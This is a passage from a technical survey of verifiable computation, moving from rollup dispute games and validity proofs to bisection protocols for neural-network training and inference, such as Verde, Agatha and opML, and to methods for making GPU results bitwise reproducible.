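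An honest party cannot protect users from a referee that misapplies the rules. This is one reason OP Mainnet has a Security Council that, together with the Foundation, can replace its contracts. Users therefore trust both bodies as well as the protocol. L2BEAT warns that the two bodies can replace the contracts without notice, leaving users no time to withdraw first.

There seems to be no public count of disputes on either rollup's main network or of their outcomes. The evidence that the protocols work comes mainly from proofs, audits and tests. A lack of known frauds could mean that the deterrent works, but it could also mean that nobody has tried to cheat.

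### From disputes to validity proofs

Rollup companies have started to replace interactive disputes, mostly to shorten the wait. Optimism (2026) announced in February that validity proofs from the company Succinct would become standard in its software, so that custodians and traders would not have to lock up money for a week. Blockworks quotes Steven Goldfeder, the head of Offchain Labs, as saying that validity proofs could not yet compete on "speed cost and maturity", though he later said this was changing.

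OP Mainnet had not made the switch by late 2026. It moved to a new type of dispute game on 24 September, but Optimism's *Upgrade 20* describes this as a change to what a result commits to. L2BEAT lists the same clocks, bonds and 73 levels of bisection.

According to L2BEAT, Base has combined secure enclaves with validity proofs since 26 May 2026. Usually, an enclave, a form of trusted hardware, reruns the transactions and signs the result. The result becomes final after one day if a validity proof also supports it, and after five days if it has only one of the two. Anyone can overturn a false signed result with a validity proof and collect the enclave operator's bond, without any bisection. Base says it made the change because of the seven-day wait and the danger that challengers could run out of money and let a false result through. The verifier's dilemma remains, though, because somebody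 still has to check signature-only results within five days.

A validity proof for every result removes the need for watchers. Succinct offers rollups this option and a cheaper one that generates a proof only in a dispute. But without watchers, a flaw in the proof system may go unnoticed. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) warns that an attacker who can forge a proof can create tokens from nothing and steal funds. The Defiant's *Base launches Azul upgrade* describes a partial safeguard on Base, where contradictory proofs automatically disable the prover at fault.

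Arbitrum plans to keep its dispute process as a fallback for validity proofs. In its design, a result becomes final within hours if a proof arrives and a committee confirms the same result. If no proof arrives, the result goes through the ordinary challenge period, and its safety again depends on somebody checking it. Offchain Labs has extended BoLD to accept validity proofs, but Arbitrum says token holders have not yet received a proposal to use them on Arbitrum One.

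## From processor instructions to neural-network operators

Rollup disputes end with a contract running one instruction of a simulated processor. Training a neural network is also a program, so two firms that return different weights could in principle settle their dispute the same way. In practice this works only for very small networks.

### Why one instruction is too small a step

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes $4096^3 = 2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The software processor that Nehab and Teixeira tested ran about 94 million instructions a second. Even if each instruction did both a multiplication and an addition, the processor would need 12 minutes to multiply the matrices. A data-centre graphics processor (GPU) needs about a hundredth of a second. For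 three image-recognition networks, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Agatha* that a simulated processor of the kind rollups use would be at least 620 times slower on average than ordinary software.

A GPU gets its speed from running thousands of threads at once, but their order can change from run to run, so there is no single sequence of states to bisect instruction by instruction. Rollups' simulated processors avoid this by running only one thread. Many programs also rely on Nvidia's closed-source cuDNN library, so a referee would have no agreed list of instructions to check.

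The states are also too large to hash at every step. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer statistics of Llama-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on an Apple M3 processor. At that rate, hashing the state at each step of a 100,000-step training run would take more than 17 days. In a processor trace, a party can update its Merkle tree quickly because each instruction changes only a few words, but a training step changes nearly every weight, so the party has to rebuild the whole tree.

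### Agatha and opML

Neural-network software already divides the work into pieces larger than processor instructions. It describes a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operator and each edge carries a tensor, an array of numbers, from one operator to another. If the parties list the operators so that each comes after the ones whose results it uses, they can bisect the list.

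Agatha, the system that Zheng and colleagues built for Ethereum, settles disputes about inference in two phases. The parties run the network at full speed and find the first operator where their results differ. They then break that operator into basic operations, such as single additions and multiplications, and find the first of those where their results differ. The contract implements eighteen basic operations and carries out the disputed one.

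Using two phases saves memory. VGG16, an image classifier, has 186 operators and 30 billion basic operations, and a record of all the basic operations would take more than 600 gigabytes. With two phases, a party records the 186 operators and then the basic operations inside just one of them. Checking increased the time to run a network by 3.0% on average. An undisputed result costs about as much as three ordinary Ethereum payments, and a dispute that goes all the way to the contract costs about as much as 86.

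*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) started from the processor instead. It compiles a network twice, once for fast execution and once into instructions for a simulated MIPS processor, where disputes take place. That processor can't use a GPU and can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, while a language model with seven billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes. *opML* therefore adds an outer phase like Agatha's, so that only the disputed operator runs in the simulator. The simulator starts with only hashes of the data in memory and fetches each piece when the program needs it.

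If a network has $n$ operators of $m$ instructions each, the Merkle trees then need on the order of $m+n$ leaves instead of $mn$. For a thousand operators of a billion instructions each, they need about a billion leaves instead of a trillion. But when the parties move from one phase to the next, the simulator must start from exactly the operator inputs that both accepted. Checking this directly on Ethereum would cost too much, so opML uses a validity proof that the starting memory is correct.

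Both systems run an operator in two versions, a fast one and a step-by-step one, and an honest party could lose if their results differed by even one bit, so Zheng and colleagues tested Agatha's contract on about 7,500 awkward floating-point cases. Both systems also replace much of the floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, which slightly reduces the network's accuracy.

*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper about having models rank one another's answers, reports that ORA's blockchain service has handled millions of inferences this way without a successful attack. It describes the challenge period, typically seven days, as too long for most applications. Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented Arbigraph, a protocol that lets the parties run the disputed program in parallel. They tested it on language-model inference and matrix products, and the speed-up grew in proportion to matrix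 size.

### A graph for a whole training step

Agatha's graph covers the forward pass, in which a network turns an input into an output. Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, also handles training, so its graph has to include the backward pass and the optimizer. The backward pass goes through the operators in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient and its own running statistics to adjust the weights. Both parts also consist of operators, and software can derive the extended graph from the forward one automatically.

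A network with a single weight $w$ shows the structure. It predicts $z = wx$ for a target $y$, and the optimizer keeps one statistic, $m$. At the start of the step, $w = 2$ and $m = 2$, and the training example is $x = 3$, $y = 5$.

| Node | Part | Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward pass | $z = w \times x$ | 2, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | backward pass | $e = z - y$ | 6, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | backward pass | $g = e \times x$ | 1, 3 | 3 |
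| 4 | optimizer | $m' = m/2 + g$ | 2, 3 | 4 |
| 5 | optimizer | $w' = w - m'/8$ | 2, 4 | 1.5 |

The next training step starts with a weight of 1.5 and a statistic of 4. In a real network, each value is a tensor that may contain millions of numbers, and there can be thousands of nodes.

For every node, a party in Verde records the operator and its settings, the nodes it is connected to, and the hash of each input and output tensor. The hash of this record is the node hash. The state hash after a training step is the root of a Merkle tree over all the node hashes of that step. The state hash therefore commits the party to both the new weights and how it computed them.

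### Phase 1: finding the training step

Verde avoids hashing after every step by recording only some of the states and returning for more detail if there is a dispute.

1. During training, each party stores $N$ states at equal intervals, called checkpoints, and hashes each one.
2. If the parties' final hashes differ, they both send the referee all their checkpoint hashes. The referee finds the last one that matches.
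3. Both parties load that checkpoint and rerun the training up to the next one, this time recording $N$ states within the stretch.
4. They repeat this until the recorded states are one training step apart.

Arun and colleagues don't use halving here because a hundred hashes are only 3,200 bytes, and sending them all at once saves several rounds.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and each party keeps 20 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. In a dispute they rerun 5,000 steps and record a state every 250. They then rerun 250 steps, recording a state every 12 or 13, and finally rerun those 12 or 13 one by one. That makes about 5,263 steps. In general, a party reruns the fraction

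$$r = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots$$

of the training. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives $Nr = 1 + r$, so $r = 1/(N-1)$. With 20 checkpoints this is 1/19 of the run, and with 100 it is 1/99. In the example, 100 checkpoints reduce the work to rerunning 1,000 steps and then 10.

A party pays for the saving with storage. For Llama-8B in the 32-bit format, the figures are:

| Checkpoints | Share of training to rerun | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam's statistics |
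|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

The figures Arun and colleagues give, "a few hundred gigabytes" and "a few terabytes", cover only the weights. The next training step also depends on the optimizer's statistics, so a party needs to store three times as much to resume training. Low-rank fine-tuning takes far less storage, because the original weights never change and the party has to store them only once.

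Hashing is a smaller problem. A hundred checkpoints would take 25 minutes at the speed measured above. The real time would be longer because the state hash also covers the tensors inside the step, which that measurement leaves out.

### Phase 2: finding the operator

The parties now agree on the state before one training step and disagree on the state after it. Each reruns the step, hashes every node, and sends the referee the list of node hashes in the agreed order. A list for 5,000 operators takes 160 kilobytes. The referee computes the Merkle root of each list and compares it with the state hash that the party sent in Phase 1, so neither party can switch to a different version of the step. It then finds the first node whose hashes differ and asks both parties for their records of that node.

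This assumes that the program runs the graph as agreed, but neural-network software often splits or merges operators to run faster. *Introducing Judge* describes how Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, handles this in Judge, its system for grading AI models' answers. Judge's compiler labels each operation it produces with the original graph node it came from. It can merge operations only if their labels are identical, so a party can always trace a disputed operation back to one agreed node.

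### The referee's three cases

The two records of the disputed node must differ somewhere, and the location of the difference determines what the referee does next. In the single-weight example, suppose that firm A is honest and firm B is not.

- **The graph differs.** At node 5, B divides by 4 instead of 8, which gives a learning rate twice as high as the client asked for. The referee knows the model and the settings the client specified, so it can look up the right operator.
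- **An input differs.** If B claims that the weight entering node 1 was 4, the referee asks both parties to prove that their value belongs to the state before this step. Only A can give a Merkle proof, because both parties accepted that state's hash. If B instead feeds a gradient of 7 into node 4, the referee asks for the record of node 3, where the gradient came from. Both parties gave the same hash for node 3, because it comes before the first difference, and its record contains the hash of 3, not 7.
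- **An output differs.** The operator and inputs match, but B claims that node 3 gives 5. The referee has to multiply 1 by 3 itself.

Only the last case requires the referee to run an operator. A firm that poisons the training data will usually lose without this step, because the data are inputs to the graph and the referee can check them against the client's copy. Two honest firms whose chips round differently would also end up in the last case, so Verde requires every honest machine to return identical bits.

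### Down to a single multiplication

Suppose the disputed run has 100,000 training steps with 5,000 operators each. With halving alone, the parties would need 17 questions to find the training step ($2^{17}$ is 131,072) and 13 to find the operator ($2^{13}$ is 8,192). Verde with 20 checkpoints replaces these 30 questions with five exchanges of longer lists, four for the training step and one for the operator. The disputed operator can still be too much work for a referee, for example if it multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

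Splitting the product down to one multiplication takes another 36 halvings. The product has $2^{24}$ entries, and each is a sum of $2^{12}$ terms.

1. Each party builds a Merkle tree over the entries of its product. It takes 24 halvings to find the first entry that differs.
2. For that entry, the parties compare running totals, as in Teutsch and Reitwießner's matrix example. With 4,096 terms, it takes 12 halvings to find the first total that differs.
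3. The referee carries out the one multiplication and addition that lead to that total, using Merkle proofs that both factors come from the agreed input matrices.

Each entry is a separate sum, so nobody has to record the 69 billion running totals of the whole product. However, the parties must add the terms in an agreed order, or two honest parties may get different totals.

The referee can take over at any point along the way. For a model with eight billion parameters and the Adam optimizer, it would need roughly this much data, including Merkle proofs:

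| Referee takes over at | Halvings so far | Data it receives | Multiplications it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| one training step | 17 | 96 GB and the training batch | the whole step |
| one matrix product | 30 | 134 MB | 69 billion |
| one entry of the product | 54 | about 1.6 MB | 4,096 |
| one term of the sum | 66 | about 2 KB | 1 |

A client with a laptop can sensibly stop bisecting at a single matrix product, which takes a few seconds at most to compute. Going further would save little and require a separate way of splitting each kind of operator. A smart contract has to go further because it can do much less computation. Zheng and colleagues calculated that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices would use more than 200 times the computation Ethereum allowed in a block in 2021. Ethereum's contracts also have no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues left a contract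 version of their referee to future work.

A validity proof could replace the last rounds of bisection. Conway and colleagues suggest proving a block of $m$ instructions at once and comparing $k$ intermediate states per round, which reduces the number of rounds for $T$ instructions to $\log_{k+1}(T/m)$. For an operator of $2^{36}$ instructions, proving a block of about a million instructions and comparing 15 states per round would take four rounds instead of 36.

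*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a single search that ends at one neuron, which computes one weighted sum. The parties list all the neuron values of a forward pass in order and attach to each value a hash of all the values before it. The search ends at the first value that differs, so the parties already agree on everything that feeds into it. The referee checks the weights against a public commitment to the model and computes the sum. This is simpler than a protocol with several phases, but a party has to hash every value in the network separately, whereas in Verde it hashes whole tensors.

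### Checking a product with a random vector

A referee can also check a whole matrix product without recomputing it, using Rūsiņš Freivalds's method. Suppose a party has committed to a matrix $C$ and claims that $C = AB$. The referee picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications for matrices of the size above, instead of the 69 billion needed to recompute $AB$.

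With whole numbers, a correct product always passes because $A(Br)$ and $(AB)r$ are equal. If an entry of $C$ is wrong, it adds an error to its row of $Cr$ that depends on one entry of $r$. Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, at most one value of that entry makes the errors in the row cancel. If the referee picks each entry of $r$ at random from a million possible values, a false product passes with probability at most one in a million.

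This fails with floating-point numbers because the position of the brackets affects the rounding. Take matrices with a single entry, $A = B = 1.2$, and a machine that keeps two significant decimal digits. The exact product is 1.44, so an honest party reports 1.4. The referee picks $r = 8$ and computes:

- $A(Br) = 1.2 \times 9.6 = 11.52$, which rounds to 12
- $Cr = 1.4 \times 8 = 11.2$, which rounds to 11

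The honest party fails the check, while a party that reports 1.5 passes because 1.5 × 8 is 12. The referee could allow for small differences, but then it couldn't settle a dispute between two results that differ only in their last digits. The check is therefore useful for networks that calculate in whole numbers, as Agatha's do for most of their matrix products, but it can't replace the referee's computation in Verde.

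### Compared with duplication and with proofs

Verde requires both firms to use operators that give the same bits on every machine. Arun and colleagues measured that low-rank fine-tuning of Llama-8B took 126% longer with these operators than with the usual ones, so two runs use about as much computing time as four and a half ordinary runs. A dispute adds 1% to 5% to each party's work, depending on the number of checkpoints.

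Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes two ways to reduce the duplication. In inference, a model normally computes tokens one after another, because each depends on the ones before. A checker already has the whole text, so it can compute the model's choices at all positions in a single pass. In training, one firm runs the entire job and a second reruns only one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints.

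Rerunning only one interval of the training saves computation but weakens the guarantee. If a firm cheats in one interval out of a hundred, the second firm has a 1% chance of rerunning that interval, so cheating loses money on average only if the penalty is more than 99 times the gain. Such a penalty may be enough to stop a firm from skipping work to save money. It is less likely to stop someone who wants to plant a backdoor, which may need only a small part of the training and may be worth much more to them than the deposit.

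Validity proofs need only one run. Proofs of inference have become much faster since Arun and colleagues put the extra work at a factor of ten thousand in early 2025:

| What the prover proved | Parameters | Time for the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| inference with nanoGPT, a small language model | 1 million | about 80 minutes | Conway and colleagues, 2024 |
| one forward pass | 125 million | over a minute | Arun and colleagues, from a 2024 system |
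| one training step | 125 million | about 15 minutes | Arun and colleagues, from a 2024 system |
| inference with a large language model | up to 13 billion | about 15 minutes | Anchuri and colleagues, from a 2024 system |
| inference covering 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg, 2026 |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. Solberg's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, which is still about ten times as long as two reproducible runs. Anchuri and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that proofs typically take a thousand times the computation or more, but that figure comes from a 2022 source.

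Proving training is still much slower. At the speed Xia and colleagues reported for low-rank fine-tuning, proving the example's 100,000 steps one after another would take 139 to 278 days. Training happens much less often than inference, so a client may accept a slower proof, but probably not one this slow.

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a faster check that needs only one server. The server commits to all the neuron values of an inference, and the client picks a random path from an output neuron back to the input and checks every neuron on it. They found that checking single neurons at random was not enough, because the differences between two models often appear only in the late layers. Producing the proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The check can detect that the server used a substantially different model, but it might miss a slight change to one answer. In their tests,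 several methods of forging the values failed, and they conjecture that forging is hard in general.

Proofs do not remove the problem of rounding either. According to *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a prover would have to fix the order of additions, which slows the GPU down, or prove that each result lies within an acceptable range, and current proof systems for neural networks support neither. TAO's own system narrows a dispute to one operator but accepts small differences.

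## Making honest runs identical to the last bit

Verde deals with rounding by requiring every honest machine to return identical bits. If that requirement holds, any mismatch shows that somebody departed from the agreed program, and exact bisection works for neural networks as it does for processors. The argument has five steps:

1. Given the agreed program, its inputs and a state, every honest run on every permitted machine produces the same next state, bit for bit.
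2. Two states have the same hash only if they are the same state.
3. The search has found a step for which both parties gave the same hash before it and different hashes after it.
4. So at least one party did not carry out the step as agreed.
5. The referee's own machine is a permitted one, so the referee gets the honest result by carrying out the step and can see whose hash is wrong.

Honest machines may not always produce identical results when running neural networks. A single mismatch, even in the last digit of one weight, is enough for the referee to rule against an honest firm. The referee's machine must also produce the same results, even if it is only a client's laptop.

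### What has to stay the same

Most neural-network software has a "deterministic mode", but this only makes a program give the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish this from bitwise reproducibility, which two firms with different machines need. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for the causes of differing results in inference software, and Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, did the same for training. Their findings together give ten things that have to match:

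| What can vary | Why the bits change | One way to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of additions | The machine rounds every partial sum | Prescribe one order |
| Kernel (the GPU program for an operation) | Libraries hold several kernels for one operation and select one by tensor shape and hardware | Prescribe the kernel |
| Multiplying and adding | Some machines round once, others after each operation | Always round twice |
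| Numbers very close to zero | Apple GPUs replace them with zero, Nvidia GPUs keep them | Replace them everywhere |
| Functions such as exp and sin | IEEE-754 does not fix how they round | Use the same code everywhere |
| Precision | Low-precision units from different makers round differently, even when they add in the same order | Use FP32, or sums that need no rounding |
| Random numbers | Each maker's generator turns the same seed into different numbers | Compute the $i$-th number directly from the seed and $i$ |
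| Batch | The number of examples in a batch affects the choice of kernel, and their order affects the sums | Prescribe both |
| Library version | New versions bring new kernels | Prescribe the version |
| Division across GPUs | Each GPU adds up only part of a sum | Prescribe how to combine the parts |

The row on multiplying and adding is the least obvious. Suppose a machine keeps two significant decimal digits and computes 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.04. Compilers choose between these methods differently depending on the chip.

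Not all of these effects are small. Cankaya found that a major update of Nvidia's libraries changed a language model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%. Batch size matters because a service usually processes several customers' requests together. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in the batch often affected a result, but their content never did.

Some kernels also let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so even one GPU can give different results for the same input. In Cankaya's inference tests, this happened only in a kernel for certain models compressed to whole numbers. According to Rhyner and colleagues, it is common in the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, so it matters more for training.

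### RepOps: one fixed loop out of three

RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operators, prescribes the order of additions and leaves everything else as free as possible. Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL library, from 2023, as the first open-source software to take this approach, and extended it to language models. Their matrix multiplication consists of three nested loops:

```
for each row i of A:              any order
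    for each column j of B:       any order
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:     always this order
            total = total + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = total
```

Each entry of the product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute the entries in any order and any number at once. It only has to keep the 4,096 additions for each entry on one thread. A product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has 16.8 million entries, enough to keep thousands of threads busy. With 256 by 256 matrices, there are fewer entries to compute in parallel, and RepOps takes about 200% longer than the usual software.

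Arun and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the extra time on larger matrices. The figure is less than 30% in their introduction and 30% to 60% in a later section, while their benchmarks show about 35% on an Nvidia T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. The benchmark figures are probably the most reliable because they are for specific hardware.

The extra time for whole models varies much more:

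| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (low-rank fine-tuning) |

Arun and colleagues attribute the poor results on the T4 partly to its small memory, and those for DistilBERT to operators they had not optimized. Two firms that train Llama-1B use as much computing time as 3.3 ordinary runs on A100s and 9.5 on T4s. The T4 figure only just fits the claim that the whole system uses less computing time than ten ordinary runs.

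These figures compare FP32 with FP32, but most developers now train in 16 bits or fewer, which is faster. Arun and colleagues chose FP32 because GPUs follow IEEE-754 most consistently in that format. A client who would otherwise use a 16-bit format therefore incurs more overhead than the table suggests.

Gensyn has since begun using RepOps in its grading system, Judge. Gensyn says that Judge's compiler also guards against race conditions and loops that visit items in no fixed order, either of which could change a result even if every kernel were reproducible. The research won a best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May, for *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026).

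### Logging the doubtful roundings

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let every GPU add in its own order. The trainer computes in FP64, which has 53 significant binary digits to FP32's 24, and rounds the result of each layer to FP32. Differences in the order of additions usually affect only the last digits of the FP64 result, so rounding removes them. Two honest results still differ after rounding if they fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two adjacent FP32 numbers.

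The trainer therefore keeps a log of its roundings, and an auditor who repeats the training corrects its own roundings to match. Suppose, for simplicity, that both round to whole numbers:

| Trainer's result | Trainer rounds to | Log | Auditor's result | Auditor would round to | Auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3001 | 2 | down | 2.3002 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.4999 | 2 | down | 2.5001 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.9999 | 3 | ignore | 3.0001 | 3 | 3 |

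In the last row, the trainer did round up, but an auditor who rounded 3.0001 up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if its result differs from the rounded number by more than some threshold.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They tried every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types, and the trainer and the auditor always ended with identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor.

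The logs are the main overhead. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte ($3^5 = 243$), but a step still produced 18 to 22 megabytes for GPT-2 and 91 to 105 for ResNet-50. The full ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, which would make a log of roughly seven terabytes. Almost all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 25 roundings per step out of hundreds of millions for ResNet-50, and about 21 out of tens of millions for GPT-2. But nobody could tell in advance which roundings would need correcting, and a single uncorrected one would have changed the state hash.

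The method depends on knowing how far two GPUs' results can differ. Srivastava and colleagues chose a bound that worked in their tests, but Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees it. If two honest results differ by more, the parties' weights may diverge and the protocol may convict an honest party. Arun and colleagues also criticize the size of the logs, though they wrongly attribute the 18 megabytes to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was smaller, which strengthens their point, because larger models have larger layers and would need larger logs.

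The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice, because the trainer writes it and it in effect becomes part of the agreed program. With 21 doubtful roundings, a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose among $2^{21}$, or about two million, versions of one training step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that all these versions come from the right data and settings, and that they differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. A trainer could pick the version it likes best but could not plant a backdoor of its choice. They leave a full analysis to future work.

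This defence depends on the auditor following the log only near a midpoint, but the correction rule as written does not check for this. A trainer could log "up" for 2.3 and the auditor would use 3. A referee in a dispute would have to reject such entries.

### Runs on many GPUs

Developers train large models on many GPUs at once, which splits sums across the GPUs. If each GPU handles part of a batch, for example, the network has to add up all their gradients, and the order of addition can depend on how many GPUs there are and how they are connected. Arun and colleagues left this problem for later, and Srivastava and colleagues did not cover it.

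Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, for 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs in six machines. To make the sums reproducible, they fixed the order of addition at every level. Each GPU adds up the gradients for its own share of the batch, the eight GPUs in each machine add their totals in numerical order, and the machines then combine their totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. The training data form a single numbered sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

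An auditor with one device can therefore do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and add the results in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues released software that replays any step on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors, and they published a hash of the state after each step. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Donaghy report includes no replay on a different number of devices, so its strongest claim still needs a published test.

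On a single machine, RepOps's 16-bit kernels were 12.2 times slower than optimized PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained in 8-bit whole numbers, which add without rounding, so their sums are the same in any order. This let them use the GPUs' fast matrix units, but training was still 6.8 times slower than 16-bit PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The loss, which measures prediction error, also drifted from that of a 16-bit model trained on the same data. Hashing added about 6 seconds to a step that otherwise took 22. A dispute protocol could avoid most of this extra time by hashing only at checkpoints, as Verde does.

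Rhyner and colleagues extended sums that need no rounding to a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two, and each number is a small multiple of that scale. If all the blocks in a sum have the same scale, every product is a whole number of at most 144 in magnitude, in a suitable unit. A sum of 4,096 such products cannot exceed 589,824 in magnitude, and FP32 stores every whole number up to 16.8 million exactly. No partial sum needs rounding, so the order of additions does not affect the result.

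In practice the scales differ, and some sums need more digits than FP32 has. Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, computes an upper limit for each sum from a few statistics about the rows involved. If the limit is low enough, the system keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. In one training run, 99.2% of the matrix entries needed no more digits than FP32 has. When several GPUs share a sum, they combine their exact partial sums and round once, at the end.

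Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, using one GPU and then four. All the runs had the same losses, weights and optimizer statistics, bit for bit. With the makers' own libraries, the AMD and Nvidia losses differed from the first step onward, by up to 20%. However, the four-GPU runs in this comparison divided the work without splitting any sum between GPUs. They tested split sums separately, on AMD GPUs only, by changing the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps. The result still matched a run on one GPU.

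In tests on AMD GPUs, training with exact sums was 12% to 77% slower than ordinary 4-bit training. With large batches, it was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the GPU makers' kernels, for example that they don't round a sum that FP32 can store exactly.

So multi-GPU training can be made reproducible, at least on 48 GPUs of one type or on four of either make. Nobody seems to have published a test on the thousands of GPUs used to train the largest models.

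### Reproducing the vendor's rounding instead

Engineers may not want to give up libraries that makers such as Nvidia have tuned for years, especially for disputes that may never happen. Cankaya keeps the fast software and records enough about each run to repeat its rounding. Cankaya ran vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models, without changing them or switching on a deterministic mode. Except in the kernel with the unordered additions, repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division across GPUs and batch size were the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from one pass to the next, so the firm has to log one extra number per pass.

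The referee does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one exponential instruction, it uses a four-gigabyte table of the GPU's output for every possible input. The program exactly reproduced a full forward pass of a four-billion-parameter model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise exactly reproduced matrix products in three low-precision formats from three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Imitation may be slow, but a referee has to imitate only the disputed operator.

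With this approach, the client has to name a GPU model and a set of software versions, and both firms have to use them. That brings back the weakness of voting among firms with the same software, because a bug in a library gives both firms the same wrong result and no dispute begins.

Firms that serve models to the public cannot easily keep the batch size constant, so Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines developed kernels whose results do not depend on it (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Estimates of the slowdown differ. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 61.5% for the original kernels and 34.35% for LMSYS's own version. For the original, Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, while Rhyner and colleagues list a running time 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

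The methods differ in what they cost and in how much freedom they leave the firms:

| Method | What honest firms may do differently | Tested on | Running time, ordinary = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded configuration (Cankaya) | nothing that affects rounding | inference | about 1 |
| Batch-invariant serving (LMSYS) | number of requests in a batch | inference | 1.34 |
| Logged roundings (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPU type | training on one GPU | 1.2 to 1.7 |
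| RepOps in FP32 (Arun and colleagues) | GPU type | training and inference on one GPU | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| RepOps in 8 bits (Donaghy and colleagues) | type and number of processors | training on 48 GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 |
| Exact 4-bit sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | GPU maker and number of GPUs | training on up to four GPUs | 1.1 to 1.8 |

The ordinary runs differ between rows. Donaghy and colleagues compared 8-bit training with compiled 16-bit PyTorch, whereas Rhyner and colleagues compared 4-bit training with other 4-bit training.

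A firm cannot train with the vendor's libraries and switch to reproducible kernels only if someone disputes the result, because the reproducible run would end in different weights from those the firm had committed to, and the firm would lose. It has to use the slower kernels on every run, although disputes may be rare. With a recorded configuration, only the referee does the slow computation, and only in a dispute, so this is the better choice for inference if the client accepts a single type of GPU.

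For training, the unordered additions in the backward pass are still an obstacle. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, which covers reinforcement learning, tells users to uninstall a fast attention library, turn on a deterministic mode in the training software and use a fixed method for combining sums across GPUs.

Some firms may accept these slowdowns to find faults in their own training runs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *OpGuard*, propose comparing runs bit by bit to catch bugs and hardware glitches that averages such as the loss can hide. Most of them work at ByteDance, which trains large models. Even with the largest slowdown in the table, two reproducible runs take as long as 10 to 14 ordinary ones, far less than a validity proof of training requires.

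## Accepting honest differences within a tolerance

Enforcing identical bits either slows the firms down or ties them to one type of GPU. They could instead use any hardware and libraries, and treat two results as the same if they differ by less than a stated limit, the tolerance. But a tolerance breaks the argument that makes bisection work, even though neural networks usually give nearly the same answers when their numbers change slightly.

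### Why bisection breaks

Unlike equality, closeness within a tolerance is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 is close to 1.008 and 1.008 is close to 1.016, but 1.000 is not close to 1.016. If two firms return 1.000 and 1.016 and the referee computes 1.008, the firms' results differ by more than the tolerance, but each is within the tolerance of the referee's.

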